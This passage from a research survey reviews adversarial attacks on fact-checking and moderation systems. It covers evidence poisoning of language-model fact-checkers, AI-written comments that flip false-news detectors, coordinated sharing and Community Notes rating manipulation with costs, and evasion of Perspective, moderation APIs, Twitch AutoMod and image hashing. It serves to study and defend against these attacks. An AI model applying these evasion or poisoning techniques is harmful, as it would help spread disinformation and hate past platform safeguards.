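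Newer models have the same weakness. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced one, two or all three with poisoned ones. Changing a decisive name, number or date in a genuine document did the most damage on average. Asked for a direct judgement, GPT-5.4 chose the right one of six labels for 50 percent of claims with clean evidence, 39 percent with one altered document, 33 percent with two and 18 percent with three. The drop caused by one altered document is more informative than the drop caused by three, which left no genuine evidence. However, the researchers supplied the documents directly, so the test did not include retrieval.

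Some of the worst results that Wang and colleagues report are less alarming than they look. When GPT-5.4 used a method that builds arguments for and against a claim, one altered document cut its accuracy from 52 to 9 percent, but a score that gives partial credit for near misses fell only from 83 to 61. Many of the errors must therefore have been neighbouring labels, such as "mostly false" instead of "false".

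### Poisoning the evidence a model learns from

All of these attacks reach a finished system through the documents it consults. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) planted evidence earlier, while the model was being trained, in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, a study led from the University of Galway.

Their system retrieves sentences by cosine similarity and passes them to DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained on labelled claims and retrieved evidence to predict verdicts. The researchers used two collections of claims with evidence from web reports. They used Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to write five misleading sentences for every training claim. These sentences supported false claims, opposed true ones and made half-true ones seem closer to true or false.

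Each of the five sentences used a different tactic. To dispute the true claim that the Millau Viaduct is taller than the Eiffel Tower, one sentence might cite an invented measurement, and another might cite an engineering institute that disagrees. A third might explain the viaduct's reputation differently, a fourth might say the claim holds only under an unusual definition of height, and the fifth might say no official record supports it.

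| | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Possible verdicts | 3 | 6 |
| Training claims | 1,612 | 10,065 |
| Genuine sentences | about 248,000 | about 627,000 |
| Planted sentences | 8,060 | 50,325 |
| Planted share of the corpus | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| Largest planted share of retrieved slots | 17.4% | 35.2% |
| F1 with clean evidence | 0.56–0.57 | 0.27 |
| F1 after poisoning | 0.52–0.53 | 0.13–0.14 |
| F1 after poisoning, with the GLAD defence | 0.56–0.57 | 0.24 |

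(The F1 figures are averages of five runs, and the ranges cover two retrieval models.)

The planted sentences made up 7.4 percent of the corpus but filled 35.2 percent of the retrieved slots, largely because of the experiment's design. Each claim had ten slots, so 35.2 percent is three or four sentences, and the attacker had written five specifically for that claim.

Qazi and colleagues report that poisoning lowered F1 by up to 46.9 percent, a relative fall from 0.28 to 0.15 in a single run on LIAR-RAW. The system was weak even before the attack, and 0.15 is close to what guessing among six verdicts would give. Averaged over five runs, the loss was still about half on LIAR-RAW but only about 7 percent on RAWFC, not much more than the variation between runs.

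The researchers planted sentences only in the training evidence, and all the evidence the system retrieved during testing was genuine. The 35.2 percent therefore refers to the training evidence, and the fall in F1 shows that the model had become worse at judging genuine evidence. A likely reason is that true claims kept the label "true" while being paired with evidence against them, which would teach a model to misread or ignore evidence. The experiment doesn't measure what happens when someone plants a page about a claim that an already trained system is about to check.

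The researchers attribute the larger loss on LIAR-RAW partly to its finer-grained verdicts, since a small shift is enough to move a claim from one label to the next. Planted sentences also made up a larger share of the evidence in LIAR-RAW, which has about 62 genuine sentences per training claim, compared with about 154 in RAWFC. Five sentences were planted in each case. Because the datasets differ in both respects, it is unclear which difference mattered more.

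### GLAD's two signals

GLAD, the defence that Qazi and colleagues designed alongside the attack, filters evidence after retrieval. The system retrieves 20 sentences, and GLAD scores each one for suspicion and passes the ten least suspicious to the model.

The first signal GLAD uses is a sentence's average cosine similarity to the other 19, with a low average treated as suspicious. Genuine reports of the same event should resemble each other, whereas a planted sentence has to resemble the claim while contradicting those reports.

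The second signal is wording. GLAD sorts the 20 sentences into three groups by the words and word pairs they use, giving more weight to rarer ones. It then treats a sentence as suspicious if its vocabulary is far from the largest group's or if it belongs to a small group. GLAD rescales both signals to run from 0 to 1 and averages them.

GLAD removed 70 to 86 percent of the planted sentences. It always discards half of what the system retrieved, so a random filter would remove about 50 percent. The first signal alone removed 57 to 78 percent. The wording signal alone removed only 17 to 27 percent, far worse than chance, perhaps because planted sentences share so many words with the claim that they look typical. Yet adding it to the first signal improved the result in all four combinations of collection and retrieval model, which the researchers had not expected.

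On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73 percent of the lost F1 with one retrieval model and 80 percent with the other. TrustRAG, an earlier defence, recovered 47 and 70 percent, and another, RAGDefender, recovered 8 and 3 percent. The recovery rates on RAWFC, 72 and 139 percent, mean little because F1 had fallen only slightly there. Without an attack, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, so an operator could leave it on permanently.

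In these experiments, the attacker didn't know about GLAD and used one language model to write everything. The test evidence was clean, so the results show only how well GLAD protects training.

Both signals assume that genuine sentences are in the majority. But Fact2Fiction's passages made up about two thirds of the evidence DEFAME retrieved, so the genuine passages might look like the outliers. He and colleagues tried a filter with the opposite assumption, that planted passages resemble each other unusually closely, and it cut their attack's success rate against DEFAME from 42 to 26 percent. Which assumption is right depends on how much the attacker has planted, which a defender cannot know directly.

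### Who can alter the evidence

All these experiments give the attacker some control over the evidence, and one could object that serious fact-checkers rely on sources that outsiders can't edit. The objection is strong against camouflage, which failed whenever the original sentence survived, but weaker against planting, which only adds text. The documents in AVeriTeC, as He and colleagues point out, came through Google Search from nearly 400,000 sources, including sites where anyone can post.

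Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors reverse vandalism within a few minutes on average, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Subtler or better organised edits can last much longer. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite a political disinformation campaign on the Croatian Wikipedia that went on for almost a decade.

Some collections of training images are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, its new owner can serve any image they like. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections. They also found that Wikipedia produces downloadable copies of its content on a predictable schedule, so a false edit made just before the copy stays in it even if editors remove the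 edit from the site minutes later.

Qazi and colleagues cite this work as proof that contaminating a web corpus is practical. It does show that controlling a small part of one can be very cheap. But the Galway attack needed 3.1 to 7.4 percent of the corpus, at least 300 times as large a share, and sentences matched to particular claims. The $60 bought images on whatever domains had expired. Six of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues examined have since adopted checks that detect altered files.

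Someone who wants to mislead a system that searches the live web can open a new website cheaply and legally, without needing an expired domain. The harder part is getting a search engine to rank the site and a fact-checker to trust it. Publishing in bulk, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does, is one way to try. The experiments barely address this problem, because the researchers placed their texts in the evidence store or gave them directly to the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems also use a document's source, publisher and date, which their attack does not account for. The attacks would presumably succeed much less often against a system that gave little weight to unknown publishers.

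Limiting a fact-checking system to a short list of trusted sources protects it best on subjects those sources already cover. They may have nothing on an hour-old rumour, in which case the system would have to answer "not enough information" and leave the rumour unlabelled. The alternative is to search the open web, where planting evidence is easiest, and claims without genuine evidence were the easiest targets for both Grover's articles and ADMIT.

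## Simulated attacks on comments, sharing patterns and user ratings

Some false-news detectors use comments and shares as clues because replies can contain doubts or corrections, and people who share one false story often share others. These clues are useful when no fact-checker has examined a story yet, but anyone with an account can add to them. An attacker can therefore change the detector's verdict on someone else's published article without editing it.

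Community Notes, which depends on users' ratings, is exposed in a similar way.

### Comments that change a verdict

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, built a text generator that writes misleading comments on news articles. The generator learns from real comments, and a second model is trained to distinguish its output from them, which pushes it towards natural wording. Another part of the training keeps the comments close to the headline's topic. A stand-in detector shows which comments move the verdict in the direction the attacker wants.

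Under a headline about why Hollywood no longer cast Renée Zellweger, MALCOM generated the comment "why do we need to ruin this season". The comment would hardly persuade a reader, but it only has to resemble those that a detector associates with the attacker's preferred label.

Le and colleagues tested MALCOM on celebrity news and Twitter rumours, with about 5,000 items each. When the attacker had full access to the detector, articles received the attacker's preferred label 98 and 97 percent of the time. Against five detectors it had not trained with, MALCOM got articles labelled as real news about 90 percent of the time. Many of these would have received that label anyway, since the paper's baseline, apparently the rate without a malicious comment, averages about 54 percent for the five detectors. If that is what the baseline measures, the comments changed about three quarters of the remaining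 verdicts.

The main test favoured the attacker, because the articles had no other comments and the stand-in detector was trained on the same data as its targets. The detectors were also mediocre, with F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.78. With up to 20 genuine comments present, MALCOM still succeeded at least 80 percent of the time against the detector it had access to, using two malicious comments for every five genuine ones.

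A spelling filter caught few of MALCOM's comments but discarded about a third of the real ones. People correctly identified machine-written comments 61 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. But with only 46 responses, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot them.

Later attacks use general-purpose language models. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) had three models write comments that distorted facts, confused the argument or played on emotions. These comments lowered an earlier detector's F1 score by more than 18 percent on posts from the Chinese social network Weibo.

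Other detectors analyse the whole tree of replies beneath a post. *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a language model writes a reply and a program attaches it to the most influential message in the tree. The program repeats this until the detector stops classifying the post as a rumour or the attacker reaches a limit on replies. An attacker may not need to write anything new. Wei and colleagues cite research in which attackers misled detectors by selectively inserting real comments, which a filter for machine-written text would miss.

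### Learning whom to have share a story

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, attacked detectors that use sharing patterns. These detectors are graph neural networks, which judge an item partly by the items linked to it. Each story is linked to the users who shared it, and each user to the other stories they shared. A false story looks less suspicious if its sharers usually share reliable news.

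In a direct attack, an account with a good record shares the false story. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the false story then shares reputable ones, which improves the account's record and makes the false story look more credible. Wang and colleagues focused on indirect attacks because they are less conspicuous.

The simulated attackers controlled three groups of accounts drawn from real Twitter data on stories checked by PolitiFact and GossipCop, which checked celebrity news.

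| Group | Earlier shares per account | Accounts, PolitiFact | Accounts, GossipCop | New shares allowed per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Compromised accounts | More than 10 | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Paid workers | More than 20, all of real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

This allowed at most 350 new shares in the PolitiFact network, which already had over a million, and 3,000 in the GossipCop network, which had three million.

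The groups learned which shares to make through deep Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which a neural network estimates the long-term value of each possible action. The estimate follows the rule

Q(s, a) = R + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here s is the current network of shares, a is a new share, and R is the immediate reward. The last term is the value of the best next action, which γ discounts because it comes later. Once the groups had used their budgets, they all received a reward of 1 if a stand-in detector misjudged the target story and −1 if it didn't. Because they shared the reward, they learned to work together.

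The next table shows the percentage of false target stories that three types of detector classified as real, under the learned attack and when shares were added at random.

| Detector | PolitiFact, random | PolitiFact, learned | GossipCop, random | GossipCop, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45 | 92 | 28 | 64 |
| GAT | 14 | 33 | 6 | 21 |
| GraphSAGE | 13 | 28 | 25 | 36 |

The 92 percent success rate applies only to GCN, and the other rates are much lower. GCN takes a weighted average of neighbouring items, which a few new links can shift. The detectors were between 80 and 88 percent accurate before the attack, and the success rate counts every target misclassified afterwards, so it may include some existing errors. GAT misclassified 33 percent of the PolitiFact stories it had originally classified with low confidence, and 18 percent of the rest. The table also gives 33 percent, so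 it may cover only the easier, low-confidence targets.

Widely shared stories were harder to disguise. With ten paid workers, the attack fooled GCN on 30 percent of false PolitiFact stories with fewer than 10 shares, but on only 6 percent of those with at least 100. This limits the danger, because widely shared stories reach the most people. However, every popular story starts with few shares, so an early attack could still matter if a platform is slow to check the story again.

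The researchers sorted ordinary accounts by their sharing history and assumed that an attacker could control them, so the simulated bots were not necessarily real bots. The attacker could also see the entire network and knew the detector's type but not its internal settings.

By mid-2026, according to Wei and colleagues, researchers had moved on to simulating whole campaigns. In some simulations, networks of accounts run by language models post, comment and respond to corrections over many rounds. In others, bots learn when to interact so that they gain influence without being detected. Wei and colleagues call for tests with smaller budgets and less feedback. They also point out that attackers have conflicting aims, because coordinated accounts can give a story more exposure but make the campaign easier to flag.

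### How Community Notes ranks a note

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide which notes appear. X and Meta instead use a method adapted from film recommendation, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, summarise as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The term μ is the average rating across the whole system, and i_u measures how generous a particular rater is. The terms f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side. The note's own score, i_n, is what remains after accounting for these factors, and it generally has to exceed 0.40 for the note to appear.

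The calculation is like drawing a straight line through a note's ratings, with the raters' positions along the bottom of the chart. The height of the line at the centre is i_n. Suppose μ and every rater's generosity are 0.17, the values Selvam and colleagues use. Subtracting both leaves 0.66 for a helpful rating and −0.34 for an unhelpful one. If everyone at position 0.5 finds the note helpful and everyone at −0.5 doesn't, the line crosses the centre at 0.16 and the note stays hidden. Another thousand supporters at 0.5 would make no difference. If both sides find the note helpful, the line is flat at 0.66 and the note appears. (The real calculation also pulls the estimates towards zero, which matters most when there are few ratings.)

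### Manufacturing agreement

A rater's position depends only on their past ratings. Someone who controls several accounts can exploit this by having some rate like one political side and some like the other, then having them all support the same note. The formula treats this as agreement between opponents.

Selvam and colleagues from Stanford University and X's Community Notes staff tested this on a copy of X's public data from January 2025. Their 100 simulated accounts reached positions between −0.4 and 0.4. The team then calculated how many notes less than two weeks old could cross the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings.

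| Notes with an original score below | Added raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Added raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7 percent, but the simulated accounts reached only the narrower range, so 7.0 percent is better supported. Notes scoring below −0.05, the level at which X rates a note unhelpful, could not cross the threshold this way. A low score doesn't mean a note is false, since many notes lack support from one side.

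Another odd property of the formula is that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If a note's supporters are all clustered on one side, a single unhelpful rating from someone further out on that side tilts the line and raises its height at the centre.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs about $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month. This is probably too low for a first attempt, because accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate, and the estimate leaves out the work of building their rating histories. Each simulated account rated 100 other notes to reach its position, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the paper's price of 5 cents a rating. Reusing the accounts would spread these costs over many notes.

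### Burying a note

The same method can push a visible note below the threshold, and Selvam and colleagues found that a few ratings would be enough for many notes. Hiding a note may also be easier to sustain than promoting one, because a promoted note attracts new ratings that can remove it again, while few people see a hidden note.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on whole groups of notes. The researchers ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Even when all raters were honest and there was no political polarisation, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes.

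When about 20 percent of raters marked down every helpful note from one side, the algorithm published none of those notes, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or favoured notes from a particular side, as few as 5 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes. When raters marked down helpful notes from both sides without coordinating, the algorithm broke down completely once they made up about 12 percent of all raters.

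The algorithm filters out raters whose judgements match the final results less than two thirds of the time. This worked well against small numbers of dishonest raters. But once there were enough of them to change the results, their ratings matched those results and the filter kept them.

These percentages are compatible with the figure of fewer than ten ratings, which applies to one carefully chosen note. X's data listed about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5 to 20 percent of them would be roughly 58,000 to 231,000 accounts. Many of the listed raters may be inactive, in which case an attacker would need fewer.

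### Notes written by AI

Neither study tested notes written by AI, although these now make up a large share of the notes visible on X. Truong and colleagues suggest that language models could make coordination easier by helping people write notes more efficiently. The ranking formula does not use information about who wrote a note.

Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict a note's score and political position from its text alone, with moderate accuracy. An AI writer could use similar predictions to choose wording that appeals to both sides. This could make accurate notes more acceptable, but it could do the same for misleading ones, and human raters would still have to notice which notes were misleading.

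### Whether the accounts would survive

Coordinated campaigns operate on real platforms, but most of these simulations leave out platforms' efforts to detect them. The commenting accounts in MALCOM and the sharing accounts in Wang and colleagues' study never face a ban. Selvam and colleagues calculated the number of ratings from the core formula alone, without X's other safeguards.

One of those safeguards checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. Both make it riskier to reuse accounts, the main way to lower the attack's cost. A third requires helpful ratings from both political sides, but this attack is designed to meet that condition.

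X also added a check in response to the research. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original score. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked 1 percent of raters, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the price of one note to about $3,000. This estimate comes from their cost model, so it doesn't measure how often the check stops real attempts or blocks good notes.

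These estimates depend heavily on the chance that an account survives. If each of ten accounts had a 10 percent chance of removal before the vote, and the removals were independent, all ten would survive only 35 percent of the time. In practice, if X found one account, it could use their shared rating history to find the others. Although X publishes its ratings and code, an outsider can't easily measure that risk because a simulation can't reproduce everything the company knows about an account.

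## Tests of moderation services and platforms in operation

Simulations leave out whatever a company keeps secret, so some researchers test the real services. Most of these researchers use a programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software submit a text or picture and get back a score or label. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI offer moderation APIs, which smaller websites can use to screen comments.

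### Testing a service from outside

The tester first submits items such as insults and drops any that the service lets through, because there is no detection to evade. The tester then alters the flagged items, resubmits them and counts how many pass.

Testers can run a research model on their own computers, where it stays the same and accepts unlimited queries, but the owner of a commercial service can change the service between queries and sets its price and speed. One part of the audit in *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) took two weeks of continuous requests. Testers also rarely know what data a service was trained on, so they can't rule out that it included their test examples.

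Many services return only a score and let the customer choose the threshold, so whether an attack succeeds can depend on that choice. Suppose a service gives the Eiffel Tower caption ("I'll fight anyone who says otherwise") a threat score of 0.7, which falls to 0.4 after a respelling. A website with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the original but miss the respelled version. A website with a threshold of 0.3 would flag both, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would flag neither.

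A caption that scores close to the threshold may cross it in either direction after almost any edit, so some verdicts change without any skill on the attacker's part. To distinguish evasion from this instability, a tester can compare the attack with random edits of the same size, or count the verdict changes in both directions.

### Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Perspective, a free service from Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning how likely it is to be rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Soon after Perspective launched in February 2017, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested it on altered versions of nine insulting sentences from its demonstration website. Misspelling the insults or putting punctuation or spaces inside them lowered the average score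 from 0.85 to 0.14.

A change that worked in one sentence tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a reusable dictionary of such changes, similar to Lowd and Meek's lists of innocent words. Perspective also raised false alarms. Adding "not" to the nine sentences lowered their average toxicity score only to 0.76, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 0.83.

A year later, in *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) submitted the same altered sentences, then tried a new attack that removed the spaces between words and added the word "love".

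| Average score of the nine sentences | Unaltered | 2017 alterations | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 0.85 | 0.14 | not tried |
| 2018 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

Google had evidently updated the Perspective model, and most of the old attacks no longer worked. The new attack lowered the scores of all nine sentences below 0.40, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic". The updated model also still produced false alarms. Adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82.

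Gröndahl and colleagues also tested the new attack on seven research models. The five word-based models detected almost nothing under attack, while the F1 of the two models based on letter sequences fell from 0.75 to between 0.52 and 0.55. A word-based model has no entry for a whole sentence written without spaces, but removing the spaces leaves most letter sequences intact.

Nine sentences altered by hand are enough to prove that a weakness exists, but not to estimate a success rate. The demonstration website also helped the researchers by returning a score immediately. Hosseini and colleagues note that publishers could show commenters a toxicity rating as they typed, so some commenters may have had the same help.

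Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help customers move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have also published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that people can keep studying it. These scores will be of little use for research on attacks, because nobody will be able to submit newly altered sentences to Perspective after it closes.

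### Five commercial services and five million queries

Hartmann and colleagues audited Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries based on four collections of human-labelled posts, about half of them hateful. The table gives error rates for Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments in which the abuse is mostly explicit, and ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements that demean a group without using slurs.

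| Service | Civil Comments, hate missed | Civil Comments, acceptable posts flagged | ToxiGen, hate missed | ToxiGen, acceptable posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 52% | 7% |
| Google | 2% | 58% | 36% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 17% | 33% | 6% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 75% | 1% |

(The 33 percent for OpenAI is probably a mistake. The accuracy that the paper reports for the same test implies about 54 percent.)

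Nobody had altered these posts to evade detection, so the errors are ordinary failures. They still matter for evasion because someone who can insult a group without slurs doesn't need to misspell words. Perspective's results also varied greatly by dataset. On Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, Perspective did nearly as well as Jigsaw's documentation reports, but it did much worse on the other three.

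The researchers ran two further experiments to find the cause. In one, they changed only the group named in a sentence. Using "gay" instead of a majority term raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". In the other, they hid words one at a time to see which had pushed a wrong verdict over the threshold, and these were repeatedly names of groups. The services therefore flagged many neutral descriptions, replies to hate speech and reclaimed slurs, and missed hate that named no group or used an unfamiliar name for one.

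Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The researchers read a sample of the errors on two of the collections. Depending on the service, they judged that roughly 2 to 13 percent of the posts counted as wrongly flagged were actually hateful, and that 7 to 12 percent of the posts counted as misses were not hateful.

### Paraphrases and disagreements between services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested Perspective and services from OpenAI, Google and the American AI company Clarifai with changes that someone might make innocently. They translated one sentence of a comment into German and back, or had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the text. They made one attempt per comment and used no feedback from the service.

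The translations changed few verdicts, but the paraphrases changed many. When political Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had flagged were paraphrased, it flagged only 35 percent of them again. Perspective and Clarifai also stopped flagging most of the comments they had originally flagged. Google's service switched from flagging a comment to allowing it about as often as the reverse, which looks more like instability than evasion.

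Paraphrasing can also make a harmful comment harmless, as the researchers found for 16 of the 100 paraphrased Reddit comments they read. If that sample is representative, and all the harmless paraphrases were among the 65 percent that OpenAI's service stopped flagging, about 49 percent of the comments were still harmful but no longer flagged. Some of those may have become milder, which would partly justify a lower score.

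In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested whether different systems agree about the same unaltered sentence. They combined 125 groups with stock phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, most of them hateful, and submitted them to seven systems. These were four general language models, Perspective, and the moderation services of OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral.

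The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The gaps were wider for some targets. Identical attacks on "woke people" averaged 0.94 with Mistral's service and 0.42 with OpenAI's.

These gaps exaggerate the disagreement if customers set a different threshold for each system, as they should. A score of 0.6 can mean "remove" in one system and "leave up" in another. The paper also treats a wide spread of scores within one system as inconsistency, but the sentences it tested ranged from mild insults to calls for violence, which a good system should score differently. Mistral's service had by far the narrowest spread because it gave nearly everything a very high score.

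A sentence that one website blocks may pass unaltered on another that uses a different moderation service. Researchers studying whether attacks transfer between services should therefore attribute an altered post's success on a second service to the alteration only if that service would have blocked the original.

### AutoMod, tested on Twitch itself

Twitch is a live-streaming platform where viewers write in a public chat. Its AutoMod tool screens the chat with machine learning and holds suspect messages for the streamer's moderators. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod on Twitch itself, with real accounts and real chat messages.

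The researchers started from the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts and looked for one that had adjustable moderation tools and let them post hateful text where only they could see it. Reddit and Twitch qualified. They chose Twitch because its AutoMod tool has separate filters for different kinds of hate and gives a reason for each message it holds.

Each test used three automated accounts in a stream set up for the purpose. The first posted messages within Twitch's rate limit. The second read the chat as a viewer would and recorded everything that appeared. The third received Twitch's notices about held messages, which listed the category and the offending words. The team sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025, mostly with the filters at their strictest setting. More than 107,000 of these were comments from four research datasets.

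Some messages reached neither of the two receiving accounts. Most of these contained particular slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch removes such messages before they reach AutoMod. An outsider could discover such a filter only by testing on the platform.

#### Precautions

The researchers used hateful text that was already public, and nobody outside the team saw it in the streams. Posting it broke Twitch's terms of service, and the researchers cite an American court case, Sandvig v. Barr, as protection for such research. They reported their findings to Twitch before publication.

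Twitch repeatedly banned the automated accounts, so the team had to register 30 developer accounts, about one for every 10,000 messages, some with disposable phone numbers. The researchers suspect that anti-fraud measures caused the bans, in which case the messages' volume or regularity may have mattered more than their content. Someone posting a few insults by hand would probably face a different risk, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a blocked message leads to a ban.

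#### Missed hate

| Collection | Hateful messages caught | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, real comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, machine-written implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, real implicit hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

The result for SBIC is the most worrying, because it covers only comments that every annotator had labeled offensive. On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked the same share of hateful messages as acceptable ones, so it failed to distinguish between them. In one comparison, AutoMod caught 24 percent of hateful messages, while general language models given Twitch's written guidelines caught between 72 and 86 percent. However, AutoMod has to keep up with a live chat, which may rule out slower models.

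AutoMod's main weakness was its dependence on slurs. About 90 percent of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. When the researchers replaced the name of the group with a slur for that group in 110 of the missed messages, AutoMod blocked every one. AutoMod also evaluated each message separately. It caught 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 acceptable ones.

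These misses involved no attempt at evasion. A smaller experiment tested evasion by having GPT-4o make slight changes, such as altered spelling or spacing, to 50 sensitive words and phrases. AutoMod caught all 50 in their ordinary form, but only 4 percent after some kinds of change. It did much better on a few notorious slurs, catching every altered form but one, perhaps because Twitch had prepared for variations on those words.

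#### Wrongly blocked speech

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the speaker clearly means to educate or empower. To test whether Twitch's AutoMod follows this rule, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive statements around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest one. In another test, it held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely."

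The 89.5 percent figure comes from statements built around words that AutoMod was likely to react to, so it can't be applied to ordinary chat. It suggests that a streamer who talks about disability or sexuality would have to approve many harmless messages by hand or turn the filter down. Blocking is milder here than on most platforms because a moderator can release a held message, but in a busy chat, a message released a few minutes late appears after the conversation has moved on.

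The 22 percent figure also doesn't measure how much hate viewers see, because the test streams had no moderators watching the chat, no viewers to report anyone, and none of the banned-word lists that streamers can add.

### Pictures of text, altered photographs and fingerprints

A user can also post an insult as a picture, which the service can't classify unless it first finds and reads the text. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested five cloud services in March 2023, from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They took abusive, pornographic and spam texts that a service had already flagged and turned them into pictures, using 21 methods of disguise found in real users' posts.

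Some methods reached the paper's headline error rate of 100 percent against some services. Averaged over all methods, 41 to 62 percent of the abusive texts got through, depending on the service. The method that real users had chosen most often got only 6 to 34 percent through.

The same services caught 97.8 percent of 150 ordinary harmful images, so poor detection in general doesn't explain their failures on the disguised ones. People still found a sample of the disguised images clearly toxic, rating them 4.46 out of 5 on average. But a few of the methods require the viewer to turn or flip the image first, which many people scrolling through a feed wouldn't do.

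These results are more than three years old, and newer services use models that handle text and images together. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested whether that has helped. They sent about 600,000 image queries to services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which says it built its service on GPT-4o. They altered the images in seven simple ways, such as blurring them, adding specks and changing colours, and didn't tailor the changes to any service.

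In a test on 1,000 pornographic images, the most effective of three fixed colour changes got 44 percent of the flagged images past Amazon's service, 8 percent past OpenAI's and 6 percent past Google's. Other changes varied in strength, so the researchers limited them with a structural similarity index, on which an identical picture scores 1. When they allowed the index to fall to 0.6, the strongest change succeeded 46 percent of the time against Amazon and 30 to 32 percent against the other two.

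OpenAI's service did worse on a mixed collection of sexual and violent images and images of self-harm. The same colour change got 35 percent of the flagged images in that collection past it, compared with 8 percent of the pornographic images. The service had flagged only 23 percent of the mixed collection before the change, so many of the flagged images may have been close to its threshold. The researchers counted changes from unsafe to safe but not from safe to unsafe, so some of the 35 percent could reflect unstable verdicts. They relied on the similarity index and did not have people rate how recognisable the altered images were.

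Platforms also use perceptual hashes to match uploads with banned pictures. Suppose a hash turns a photograph into 64 ones and zeros, and the platform treats two pictures as the same if at most 10 of these digits differ. Resizing the photograph might change 3. An attacker needs to change more than 10 while people still see the same picture.

Hao and colleagues attacked perceptual hashes in 2021 using small visual changes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested three widely used systems, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, and found them notably robust to black-box attacks, contrary to many earlier studies. It attributes this robustness partly to random variation in how the systems produce a hash, and proposes adding more of this variation.

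The two results could disagree because the tests differed in the hashes used, the attacker's access or the visible damage allowed. Both results concern only the fingerprint. On a platform, an uploader doesn't normally know which pictures are on the list or how close a match has to be, and the platform's classifiers still check any picture that escapes the match.

### Interfaces, platforms and unannounced changes

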